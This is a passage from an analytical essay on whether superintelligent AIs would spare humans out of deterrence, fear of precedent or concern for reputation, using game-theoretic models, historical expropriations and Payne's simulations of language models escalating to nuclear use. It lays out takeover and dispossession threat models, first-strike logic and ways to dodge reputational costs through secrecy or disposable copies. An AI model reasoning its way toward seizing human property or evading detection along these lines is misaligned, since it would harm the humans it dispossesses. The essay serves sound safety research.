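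If a war did break out, the AIs might want to limit it. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies limit wars using focal points, which are solutions that each side chooses because it expects the other to choose them. Examples include a coastline and the line between nuclear and ordinary weapons. Humans can agree to spare each other's cities because both sides have cities. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own, so a rule protecting humans would give it nothing in return.

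### Would AIs stay hidden?

The investor Albert Wenger argues in *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), a post on his blog Continuations, that fear could make superintelligences restrain themselves without any agreement. The title refers to Liu Cixin's science-fiction trilogy that begins with *The Three-Body Problem*, in which civilisations stay silent because a more advanced one might detect and destroy them. Wenger thinks superintelligences might behave similarly. An AI that gathered too many resources would show the others where it was, so it would take only what it needed to keep working on its goals. The AIs could show this restraint even if none of them shared human values.

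He compares this to mutually assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return. He points out that it arose because the secrets of the bomb leaked to the Soviet Union and a second country could build one. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison for their proposed deterrence between states, but those states would be defending themselves rather than a third party.

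Wenger is right that fear of detection could restrain an AI. It would hesitate to seize the world's power stations or kill billions of people, because either would be very hard to hide. But that fear gives it no reason to avoid harm that nobody can trace. It might still cause an epidemic, manipulate a government or take control of a company through human intermediaries. Humans who discovered a hidden AI would also become dangerous to it, because they could reveal it.

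Fear also discourages the AI that is supposed to punish an attacker, because it would have to reveal its existence and some of its abilities to strike back. The more the AIs fear being seen, the less likely one is to expose itself for the sake of humans. Nuclear deterrence avoids this problem because everyone knows that the submarines exist, even though their locations are hidden. An AI that hides completely can deter others only if they suspect it might exist.

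Hiding can also make a first strike more attractive. Suppose one AI discovers another and believes it has not been seen itself. If it strikes at once, it has a 90% chance of destroying the other and a 10% chance of dying in the counterattack. If it waits, the other has a 20% chance of discovering it and striking first, with the same 90% chance of success. Waiting therefore carries an 18% risk of destruction, compared with 10% for striking, so it strikes. Waiting would be safer if it were confident that the other would leave it alone, but hidden AIs have little opportunity to build that confidence. The civilisations that hide in Liu's novels likewise destroy any others they find.

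So a world of hidden AIs could be calm for a long time and then very violent. Wenger admits that many bad outcomes are possible, including several AIs joining forces against humanity, and claims only that stable arrangements might also exist.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Nobody can run these experiments on superintelligences, but researchers have put current language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

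On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the opponent would do. Each then announced an intention and, without seeing the opponent's choice, chose an action that could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told this was an accident.

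Threats rarely made the opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and threats as well as strikes, and after 18% of the actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation that an accident raised to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

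GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the scenario set a deadline. In its four open-ended games against other models, it was usually restrained, its opponents learned to exploit this, and it lost every game. With a time limit, it won six of eight, and its median peak on the escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and some still did just before GPT-5.2 struck. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the story.

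He also found that believable threats did not always keep the peace. When Claude played itself, both sides usually did what they said they would, but they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended by the seventh. GPT-5.2 also had a good record of following through, and its game against itself lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. These are single games, so they show that credibility can go with either outcome, but not how often each one happens.

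Earlier studies had broadly similar results. Payne reports that Rivera and colleagues (2024) found several language models prone to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation.

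The 25% figure mostly measures whether a threat can make an opponent retreat, which is harder than deterring an attack before it starts. The games begin in the middle of a crisis, and some of the prompts describe the leader's opportunity as one that may not come again. The models also had nothing of their own to lose, whereas a superintelligence that expected to be destroyed might be far more careful.

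The experiments are even less relevant to protecting humans. There were only two players, each defending its own country. Some scenarios mentioned allies, but there was no third player to attack or rescue. A closer test would add a much weaker player and record what a strong one would give up to defend it. Even then, the results would mainly apply to systems that learned to reason about war from human writing, in which countries often defend weaker ones. A superintelligence would know that writing too, but it might not rely on it to judge its own interests.

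## Would an AI that harmed humans have to fear being next?

Deterrence by rivals fails if no rival will fight for humans. The precedent argument doesn't require anyone to defend them, because the attacker holds back for fear that others will one day dispossess it in the same way.

Hanson published an early version of this argument in 1994, in an essay about uploads, human minds running on computers. He asked why short people don't rise up and kill all the tall people. They might succeed, but blond people could be next, and nobody could say where the killing would stop. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, applies the same reasoning to robots. People of working age could agree to kill all retirees and divide their savings, but they don't. Hanson thinks one reason is that such a plot is expensive to organise, so the victims would have to own a lot to make it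 worthwhile. Organising one plot would also make the next easier, so everyone would have more to fear.

He also expects it to be riskier to attack a group whose members live and work among everyone else, because they would hear about the plan early and could retaliate or suggest a different victim. This supports his advice that humans and AIs live intermingled under the same institutions. He also wants robots to gain power only gradually. The day before, also on Overcoming Bias, he had compared future humans to people choosing a country to retire to. Such retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. Under a shared law, humans could live on a "retirement income", and in a very rich economy even a small income would buy a comfortable life.

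Grace doubted this at first because she assumed that laws would protect people from AIs about as capable as they are, but not from far more powerful ones. She partly changed her mind after considering how law restrains the strongest coalition, which would otherwise take what it likes. Under law, a very large group has agreed in advance to side with the victim, so plotters have to get a majority, measured by power, to change sides at the same time. They must approach many potential allies to do that, and any of them might report the plot. If the plotters succeed, they belong to a smaller group that has just shown how to rob a minority, and some of them may be in the next minority.

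Neither obstacle depends on the AIs being kind. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that respect for property isn't a human instinct either. Hunter-gatherers typically make a successful hunter share his kill, using ridicule, ostracism and occasionally murder. Assadi thinks large societies protect property because it is a focal point, and everyone loses if people stop expecting others to respect it.

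Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take away all of Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the bigger obstacle is that everyone else would stop trusting their own property rights. People who expect to lose what they build will stop building, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy.

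### How much risk is enough?

Suppose AIs and humans own 100 units of wealth between them. A coalition of the strongest AIs owns 60, weaker AIs own 39 and humans own 1. If the coalition takes the humans' property and divides it in proportion to what each member already has, every member becomes about 1.7% richer. Let q be the chance that, because of this precedent, a member later loses everything. It comes out ahead only if

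(1 − q) × 61/60 > 1

which means q has to be below 1/61, or about 1.6%. If looting humans would create a 2% chance of losing everything, the members should leave them alone, even if the attack itself would cost nothing.

But suppose humans own 50 and the coalition owns 50. Looting would double each member's wealth, so it would pay unless the chance of losing everything were above 50%. In general, the break-even risk equals the humans' share of the two groups' combined wealth. The precedent argument is therefore much stronger for a minority with little property than for one with a lot. That is a problem for humans, who own nearly everything now. If AIs became able to take over while humans still owned 90 units and the coalition 10, even an 80% chance of losing everything later would not deter the coalition.

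Coalition members might be so strong that nobody could rob them. Assadi thinks they would still have something to lose, because the weaker AIs might refuse to work for them on the same terms. Suppose 2 of the 6 units the coalition earns each year depend on the weaker AIs. If fear made the weaker AIs produce 10% less, the coalition would lose 0.2 units a year. After five years it would have lost 1 unit, as much as it took from humans.

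Both calculations treat the coalition as a single decision-maker. A member may reason that the others will go ahead anyway, so the precedent will exist whether or not it joins, and it would only lose its share by refusing. Grace's first obstacle matters here because if the plot needs nearly every member, each refusal can stop it, and a member that reports the plot may prevent it altogether. If the plot has many more supporters than it needs, fear of the precedent gives each AI little reason to stay out.

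### Who would be next?

In *48*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, Filan questioned Assadi about the argument. One of his objections is that an American can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's place, while superintelligences might see no such resemblance between themselves and humans. They could adopt a rule that allows robbing those who do no useful work. AIs that still did useful work would have nothing to fear from this rule, so they would have no reason to strike.

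Assadi replies that every AI should expect to become useless eventually. He imagines an economy with weak, medium and strong AIs. The weak ones do useful work today, but better models will replace them, and then they will live on their savings, as humans do. A rule that lets workers rob those who have stopped working is therefore bad for any AI that expects to be replaced.

This reply assumes that AIs keep improving and that old ones can't simply be upgraded. Filan thinks AIs will probably be easier to upgrade than humans, since developers can design them for it. He also suggests that progress may eventually reach physical limits, leaving the last generation with no successor to fear. Assadi answers that an AI might still lose its job if fashions changed, just as the best makers of one toy may not be the best makers of the next. But a superintelligence could presumably learn to make the new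 toy too.

An AI has reason to fear being next only if it also wants to keep its own property after it becomes obsolete. If it wants only to fill the world with paperclips and its successor wants the same, it can hand over its savings and lose nothing it cares about. Becoming obsolete is dangerous only if the successor has different goals or the AI cares about its own survival.

Filan also asks what would happen if the strongest AIs did 60% of all work, weaker AIs did 40% and humans did none. The strongest could kill the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers. The rest of the United States could not do the same if it conquered Alaska, because it cannot copy its best workers. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could destroy their own data centres before the strongest captured them. He also expects small models will always suit some simple, repetitive jobs,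 so the strongest AIs would have to build replacements for the ones they killed.

These replies give the strongest AIs a reason to spare weaker AIs, but that reason extends to humans only if the weaker AIs would treat an attack on humans as a threat to themselves.

### Drawing the line at humans

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute that an AI that harmed humans would have to fear being next. They observe that nobody who saw a man collecting eggs from a hen in his barn would conclude that he was a thief. In the same way, AIs could respect one another's property while taking everything that belongs to humans. If AIs could inspect one another's minds, they might not even need to guess one another's intentions from past behaviour.

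Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and let the mice make the big decisions by running across a board. They can't say when or how the arrangement would end, but they are confident that humans would soon have almost all the power. They think a world where slow, relatively stupid humans owned most of the resources would be just as unstable.

Assadi would answer that mice don't understand property and can't make a bargain. He credits Grace with observing that we would gladly hire ants to clean the insides of pipes if we could explain the job to them. Humans can talk to AIs, so this barrier doesn't apply. But as Filan points out, AIs may develop ways of cooperating that humans can't follow, and explaining even simple jobs to us might become more trouble than it is worth.

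Assadi compares this to an ice-cream seller on a beach, who may not understand Amazon's corporate structure or software. Amazon doesn't take his ice cream, because both belong to the same system of property rights and he understands the part of it that concerns him. The example shows that a very unsophisticated owner can be secure. But a state stronger than Amazon protects the ice-cream seller, and people like him vote for its government. Humans living among superintelligences might have no such protector.

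Filan raises the harder case of pigs. If fear of precedent protected the weak, people who expect superintelligent AIs should stop killing pigs, to avoid teaching the AIs that the strong may kill the weak. Many people in AI safety have thought about stronger minds for years, yet Filan's impression is that most of them aren't vegetarian. Assadi replies that pigs don't respect anyone else's rights. Filan objects that this shouldn't matter, because the precedent argument depends on the killer's fear of someone stronger, not on whether the victim respects others' rights. Assadi then points out that most people have never considered how AIs might judge their conduct, whereas AIs will know from the start that stronger ones are coming. He adds that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian.

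How people treat pigs is only weak evidence against the argument. One person's diet has almost no effect on what future AIs will do, while a coalition of superintelligences might reasonably expect others to notice how it treated eight billion people. But it does show that a group can agree on rules for itself, exclude another group, and go thousands of years without feeling that the rules are in danger.

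Grace warned about a clear dividing line for two reasons. If an AI knows that everyone on its side of the line will probably join an attack, it doesn't have to risk asking them. And after the attack, the winners can tell themselves that it was a special case, because no other line is as obvious. In the worked example, that could reduce the chance of losing everything from 2% to 0.5%, well below the 1.6% needed to deter the coalition. She suggested making the line harder to see by having many kinds of robots, as well as mixtures of robots and humans. She thought it would be terrible to start with separate legal systems for robots and humans.

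Assadi considers three rules that AIs might adopt in place of existing property law. The first gives everything to a single superintelligence, which would require a singleton. The second gives property only to those with superhuman ability to coordinate. He thinks this would be hard to apply if AIs varied a lot in that ability, because many couldn't be sure they would qualify. The third gives property to all AIs and to no humans. Assadi doubts that AIs would adopt it, because most natural divisions between groups never lead to war and because AIs could also form coalitions with humans.

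But he worries that keeping AIs as slaves would make the division between AIs and humans stand out. Slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing. In 1804, after Haiti's successful revolution, its ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French there. This worry is one of his reasons for wanting AIs to have rights.

The AI-only rule seems the most dangerous of the three, because it needs no singleton and every AI knows that the rule protects it. An old AI can become weak, poor or useless, but it can't become human, so it may still feel safe even if it expects to be as weak as a human one day. Unless uploads or other mixtures blur the line between humans and AIs, an AI will fear being next only if it believes that breaking the rule for humans will weaken the rule for AIs.

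### Would one attack lead to another?

Filan raises the opposite worry, that the rule protecting property might be too fragile. Suppose each AI has a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, and their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one does so is 39% with 100 such AIs and 63% with 200. After the first seizure, the others have less reason to hold back, because the trust they were protecting is already gone. Assadi agrees this is somewhat concerning and suggests that the AIs might police one another to protect the system.

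Weaker AIs that feared being next would have a better reason to punish the looters than indifferent rivals, who gain nothing by avenging humans. In the worked example, the weaker AIs own 39 units. If they would lose 5 units by punishing the looters, doing so is worthwhile if it lowers their risk of losing all 39 by more than 13 percentage points. But the seizure would have to make them fear a risk that large, and they would have to be able to defeat a coalition that owns 61 units.

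Even when nobody cares about rules, the weak can sometimes be protected by the strong's fear that eliminating them would lead to further eliminations. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this in 2008 as a question about self-enforcing coalitions, groups whose members have no reason to turn on one another. In a simple version, any group with more than half of the total strength can eliminate everyone else, and each survivor keeps its own strength but gains none. Everyone wants first to survive, and then to share the world with as few others as possible.

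Suppose two AIs have strengths of 40 and 35, and humans have 25. Together the AIs could eliminate the humans, but the stronger AI could then eliminate the weaker one, 40 against 35. The weaker AI can foresee this, so it refuses to take part. Humans would refuse to join either AI against the other for the same reason, so all three survive.

Suppose there are three AIs with strengths of 40, 35 and 24, and humans have a strength of 1. The three AIs can safely eliminate the humans, because none of them would hold more than half of the remaining 99. Two of them could then eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two could go on to eliminate the weaker, so the weaker one refuses and all three AIs survive.

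As in Niou and Ordeshook's theory, humans who don't affect the balance among the AIs get no protection from it. The AIs in the example can also work out exactly what will happen after each attack. If they couldn't, an AI might hesitate to eliminate even a very weak group, because it wouldn't know whether it was starting a chain of attacks.

### What happened when people took everything

Assadi's clearest historical example is war communism. From 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned grain from peasants and banned private trade. According to Assadi, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Lenin soon retreated from the policy.

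The Bolsheviks were also fighting a civil war in a country that the First World War had already damaged, so these figures don't isolate the effect of expropriation. The Bolsheviks threatened nearly everyone's property at once, which is very different from an AI coalition taking only the humans' 1%. The question is whether taking a little from a distinct group has similar effects.

Portugal is a closer match. In the *Virginia Law Review* article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition. It targeted merchants of Jewish descent, many of them wealthy, and used the property it confiscated to look for more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones, since they couldn't recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the debtor. This supports both halves of the precedent argument, because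 the seizures led to more seizures and hurt people outside the targeted group. But the victims were a large part of Portugal's commercial class and owed money to many others. Losing humans who neither worked nor borrowed would disrupt an economy much less. The damage also didn't stop the Inquisition, because even the king and nobility could do little to restrain it.

Assadi argues that conquerors rarely take everything, but the conquerors he cites spared people who were useful to them. He says the Spanish gave members of the Aztec royal family noble titles to make Mexico easier to govern. The rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India. The Mongols considered killing the people they had conquered in China and turning the land into pasture, until an adviser named Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead. A superintelligence wouldn't need human nobles to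 run its territory or human peasants to pay its taxes.

The removal of the Cherokees from the south-eastern United States is harder to reconcile with the argument. According to Assadi, President Jefferson encouraged them to adopt modern farming, which needed perhaps a tenth of the land, so that settlers could have the rest. The Cherokees did so and set up a government similar to the American one. Settlers invaded their land anyway. President Jackson abandoned the policy, and the government sent the Cherokees to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi considers this unjust and also irrational, because other tribes learned that American promises were worthless and fought harder.

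He may be right about the cost of those wars. But white Americans didn't conclude that their own farms would be next, and their property stayed secure enough for the economy to keep growing. They had drawn the kind of line that Grace warned about. The Cherokees had also done much of what Hanson recommends, including adopting the institutions of their stronger neighbours. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land, but that didn't save them either. Jefferson's alternative would also have taken most of their land, through what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. If AIs followed it, humans would survive but keep only a small part of what they now own.

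Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case of total expropriation that was rational for those who carried it out. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population had lost many technologies by the time Europeans arrived. Settlers killed many of the Tasmanians, and the colonial government exiled most of the survivors to a smaller island, where the majority died. The government had employed George Augustus Robinson to negotiate with the remaining groups, and he persuaded many of them to leave with promises that the government did not keep. Assadi therefore goes too far in saying that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no central authority. Descendants of the Tasmanians still live in Tasmania.

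He draws two lessons from the case: the gap in power was enormous, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property rights. AIs that grew up inside human law would share such a system with humans. That might help, but the Cherokees had treaties with the United States and still lost their land.

### Giving AIs something to lose

An AI that owns nothing has no reason to worry about the security of property. Assadi therefore proposes letting AIs with lasting goals earn wages, sign contracts and own things such as shares and land. He doesn't think models like Claude Opus 4.5 qualify yet. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips, and it would then have savings to protect.

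Companies would train such AIs only if they expected to recover the cost, so they would need AIs that willingly handed over some of their wages. Assadi thinks this would encourage companies to work out how to give AIs the right goals. Filan objects that a company able to do this could probably train its AIs not to attack humans in the first place. Assadi mostly agrees about the first AIs, but he expects later generations to drift from those goals, and he wants property rights in place before then. He guesses that the risk of extinction, human slavery or something similar is around 5 to 10% if people follow his proposal, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI that rapidly outgrows everyone else.

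Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to own property and make contracts, but they expect trade to keep the peace. Their model has only two players, humans and AIs, so no AI can fear what another AI will do. Each player can attack or ignore the other, with these payoffs:

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

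This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have been better off with peace. Salib and Goldstein add that threatening to punish AIs wouldn't help much under current law, because a misaligned AI already expects its owner to shut it down.

A promise not to attack wouldn't help either, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce small contracts. If people gave an AI some computing power in return for a vaccine, a court could make either side pay for breaking the deal. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

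The model leaves out discounting, which means valuing later rewards less. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges, but this is true only for very patient players. If each exchange counts for δ times as much as the one before, trading forever is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. To meet that condition, players who trade once a day can discount the future by at most about 20% a year, and players who trade once a year by at most 0.06%.

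Trade also doesn't remove the danger that both sides will attack out of fear. A player that expects an attack still does better to attack, since it gets 1,000 instead of 0. If lasting peace is worth 6,000 to each side, a player should choose peace only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will too. If peace is worth 10,000, the player needs to be only about 17% sure.

Above all, humans need to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein think this could remain true even if AIs were better at every job. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 in legal fees by doing so, so she pays a slower accountant $300 instead. Similarly, an AI might hire humans to maintain its computers so that it could use all its chips for more valuable work. This works if the AI is short of chips, because people don't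 need them to live. If it is short of energy, it has to compare a human's work with what it could do with the energy that keeps the human alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI might then take the energy and let people starve.

Assadi's version has the advantage of not depending on the value of human labour. But trade and precedent would probably protect humans at different times. While AIs still need people to run power stations and chip factories, trade gives them a good reason to keep the peace, even though humans own most of the world's wealth. Much later, when humans might own only 1% of it, even a small risk of becoming the next victim could be enough to deter an AI from attacking them. The most dangerous period would be in between. If AIs no longer needed human labour but humans still owned half of everything, trade would offer the AIs little and an attack would double their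 wealth.

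## Would harming humans damage an AI's reputation among other AIs?

An AI that was sure nobody could ever dispossess it might still need other AIs to trust it. It may want to trade with them, borrow their computing power or agree on borders. If its treatment of humans led other AIs to expect it to cheat, it would lose those deals.

### How much the future has to count

In the standard model of reputation, the same players repeat a prisoner's dilemma like Salib and Goldstein's. Two AIs trade in every round, and each either keeps its side of the bargain or cheats. If both keep their side, each gets 3. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1.

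Now suppose each AI cooperates until the other cheats, and never cooperates with it again after that. Each round counts δ times as much as the one before. Cooperating forever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3 / (1 − δ)

while cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2, so the next round has to count at least half as much as this one.

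Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that there won't be a next round. A perfectly patient AI might still cheat if it sees a 60% chance that its developer will replace it before the next trade, which makes δ 0.4. If both AIs know which round is last, they will cheat in every round. They will cheat in the last one because they have no future trade to protect. That leaves them nothing to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

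An AI that harms humans hasn't cheated its trading partners, but they could respond as if it had. It would then get 1 instead of 3 in every later round. If δ is 0.9, this loss adds up to 2 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 18, so an AI would spare humans unless attacking them brought it more than 18. If only one partner in ten responded this way, any gain above 1.8 would make the attack worthwhile.

By reacting, the partners also reduce their own payoff from 3 to 1. They lose little by refusing to deal with an AI only if it would have cheated them anyway. So other AIs have a reason to shun one that harms humans only if they expect it to cheat them next, or expect trouble from third parties if they keep dealing with it.

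### Punishment by strangers

In a large economy, an AI that is cheated may never meet the cheat again. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that self-interested agents can still sustain cooperation, because cheating one of them brings sanctions from others. This can work even if each agent knows only what has happened to it. An agent that has been cheated starts cheating its own partners, they do the same, and eventually the damage reaches the first cheat. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, call these contagion strategies and associate them with large groups that have little information about past behaviour. Small groups can observe a cheat directly and exclude it.

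Reputational contagion could protect humans for as long as they trade with AIs. If people robbed by one AI stopped dealing with all AIs, the innocent ones would lose business and have a reason to restrain the thief. People who are dead or have nothing to trade cannot create this incentive, because they have no business to withdraw.

Kandori also found that if each agent carries a label that the community updates systematically, any mutually beneficial outcome is possible. This result does not determine which of these outcomes the agents will reach or who will belong to the community.

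Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out how much agents need to know about one another. A donor can pay a cost c to give someone else a larger benefit b. The recipient may never be able to repay the favour, but other donors will be more willing to help someone who has helped others. If a donor refuses, it saves c. If the next donor knows about the refusal, which happens with probability q, the first one loses b. Helping therefore pays only if

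q > c / b

In their computer simulation, the cost was 0.1 and the benefit 1, so any chance of being recognised above 10% would satisfy this condition. The 100 players averaged 2.5 interactions each per generation, and the same two almost never met twice. More successful players left more offspring. After 166 generations, every player followed the rule of helping anyone whose score wasn't negative.

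The result was less stable when offspring sometimes adopted a new strategy at random. Players who helped everybody gradually replaced those who checked scores, because both did equally well in a population of helpers. Once few players checked scores, the cheats came back. AIs might similarly stop checking one another's records during a long peace.

These models treat every victim as a possible future donor, which leaves open what standing humans would have. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) notes that when reputations are simply good or bad, eight types of norm can keep cooperation stable. All eight require a good agent to refuse help to a bad one, and the good agent keeps its reputation when it does. If AIs decided that humans had a bad reputation, perhaps because people repeatedly deleted AIs that had kept their agreements, an AI could mistreat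 humans and remain in good standing. If humans had no standing, how an AI treated them would not affect its reputation.

### What harming humans would reveal

Even without a norm about humans, other AIs might learn something from an attack. Suppose 90% of AIs are reliable partners and 10% break treaties when it suits them. Nobody can tell which is which in advance. If 30% of reliable AIs would harm humans when they had the chance, and 60% of treaty-breakers would, then the chance that an AI seen harming humans is reliable is

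(0.9 × 0.30) / (0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.60) = 0.27 / 0.33

or about 82%. Trust has fallen by only 8 percentage points. But if just 1% of reliable AIs would harm humans, the same calculation gives 0.009 / 0.069, or about 13%.

| Reliable AIs that would harm humans | Treaty-breakers that would harm humans | Trust after the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 13% |
| 30% | 60% | 82% |
| 60% | 60% | 90% |
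| 60% | 30% | 95% |

Treaty-breakers are equally dangerous to humans in the first two rows. The results differ because the reliable AIs behave differently. People reason in the same way about cruelty to animals. A bank manager learns nothing about a borrower's honesty from the fact that he sets mousetraps, since plenty of honest people do that, but she might worry about a borrower who tortures cats.

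A small fall in trust can still matter if a broken promise would do a lot of harm. Suppose a partner gains 1 from a deal if the AI keeps its word and loses 6 if it doesn't. The partner needs to be about 86% sure that the AI will keep its word, so a fall in trust from 90% to 82% would make it refuse. If it would lose only 4, the threshold is 80% and it would still accept at 82%.

Harming humans could be evidence that an AI is unreliable. Developers currently train models to be honest and, at the same time, to avoid hurting people, so a model that has lost one of these traits may have lost the other. If an AI gave up years of trade with humans for a quick gain, the attack might also show that it is impatient, and impatient AIs are the ones that cheat in the repeated game. The evidence would be strongest if the AI had promised to leave humans alone, because other AIs would have seen it break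 the kind of agreement they rely on, although they might think it took promises to equals more seriously.

But an AI that always keeps its agreements could still harm people it had promised nothing. If its goals give no weight to humans, harming them would show other AIs what it wants, which they may already know, but not whether it keeps its agreements.

The belief that trustworthy AIs spare humans can also be self-fulfilling, because AIs that want to be trusted by others who hold it will spare humans. The belief that treatment of humans is irrelevant to trust can be self-fulfilling too, since no AI would then gain trust by sparing them. Game theory gives no reason to expect one convention over the other, so a lot may depend on whether the first AIs to deal with one another are also keeping agreements with people.

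### A reputation for ruthlessness

An AI may sometimes prefer to be feared. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, published models of a chain store that fights price wars to protect its reputation. The chain has shops in, say, 20 towns, and in one town after another a local competitor decides whether to open. A price war would lose money for both sides, so in the last town the chain would rather share the market. The earlier argument about a known final round then implies that the chain should give way in every town.

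The result changes if competitors suspect that the chain might like price wars. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance of this, and a competitor loses as much from a price war as it would gain from entering peacefully. In Kreps and Wilson's model, competitors then stay out of the first 14 towns. An ordinary chain would nearly always fight there if challenged, even at a loss, because giving way once would reveal that it was ordinary and invite competitors into all the remaining towns.

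An AI could treat humans like the first town and make an example of them. If people tried to shut down one of its data centres, the easiest response might be to move its work elsewhere. A devastating response would take more effort, but other AIs would then hesitate to challenge it. If the AIs that carry out their threats against humans are also the ones that keep their treaties, as in the last row of the table, harming humans would make other AIs trust it more.

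The model doesn't support harming people who have done nothing, because the chain gains its reputation by fighting those who challenge it. Attacking humans might also be poor evidence that an AI would fight a rival. If the AI would lose only 0.2 by attacking humans, as in the worked example from the first section, it could do so even if it would never risk losing 5 in a war. Potential partners may also avoid an AI that responds to every dispute with overwhelming force.

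The Greek historian Thucydides describes an argument about which kind of reputation matters. In 416 BC, Athens sent an expedition to Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta, and demanded that it submit. In the dialogue that Thucydides wrote for the two sides, the Melians warn that every neutral city will see what happens to them, expect to be attacked too and side with Sparta. The Athenians worry more about the islands they already rule. They argue that their subjects would take friendship with Melos as a sign that Athens was weak, which would hurt Athens more than the Melians' hatred.

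The Athenians and the Melians both argued about what observers would conclude, but they disagreed about which observers mattered. An AI that needs voluntary partners is in the position the Melians described, while one that subjugates weaker AIs has the Athenians' reason to make an example of someone.

The Melians also expected Sparta to rescue them, partly because its other friends would stop trusting it if it abandoned its own colonists. Sparta didn't come. Athens besieged the island, killed the men it captured and enslaved the women and children. Eleven years later Athens lost its fleet, and according to another historian, Xenophon, the Athenians were terrified that they would suffer what they had done to the Melians. The massacre had damaged their reputation, but their older reputation from the war against Persia helped to save them. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy the city, but Sparta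 refused, citing what Athens had done for Greece in that war.

### Names, copies and records

An AI might be able to abandon a bad record and return under a new name, in which case its reputation could never fall below a newcomer's. In the repeated game, it could gain 2 by cheating and then start again. To deter this, the other AIs could refuse to cooperate with any newcomer for a while, so that it loses 2 per round. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, one round of probation means a loss of 1.8, which is less than the gain from cheating, but two rounds mean a loss of 3.42, which is enough to deter it. Honest newcomers would suffer the same loss. However, gaining control of the world's resources is worth far more than 2, and no reasonable period of probation would outweigh it.

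Copying makes it unclear whose reputation is at stake. If others judge each copy separately, an AI could protect its reputation by sending one copy to harm humans and then deleting it. If they judge all copies together, a million copies could lose their trading partners because of one copy's misconduct, which would be a very strong reason for restraint. The model's defenders might answer that somebody had tampered with that copy, and they might be right. Retraining causes a similar problem, because ten years of good behaviour is weak evidence about a system that its owner changed last week.

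Secrecy lowers q, the chance that others know. If an AI would lose 18 when everyone stopped trusting it, but the others have only a 10% chance of tracing an epidemic to it, its expected loss is 1.8.

Permanent records tied to an identity that an AI can't discard would help stop it from escaping a bad reputation by changing its name, and would partly help with copying. They would protect humans only if they included harm to humans and other AIs believed them. Broken deals are usually reported by the party that lost out, which here would be humans, and a superintelligence might find their reports easy to discredit.

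Inspecting one another's code could make AIs trust each other more while making their treatment of humans matter less to their reputations. Suppose an inspection leaves other AIs 99.9% sure that a system keeps treaties. Even if only 1% of reliable AIs would harm humans, compared with 60% of treaty-breakers, seeing the system do so would reduce their trust only to about 94%. A long record of honest trade would have the same effect. The AIs with the best reputations would therefore lose the least trust by harming humans.

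### Reputation without law

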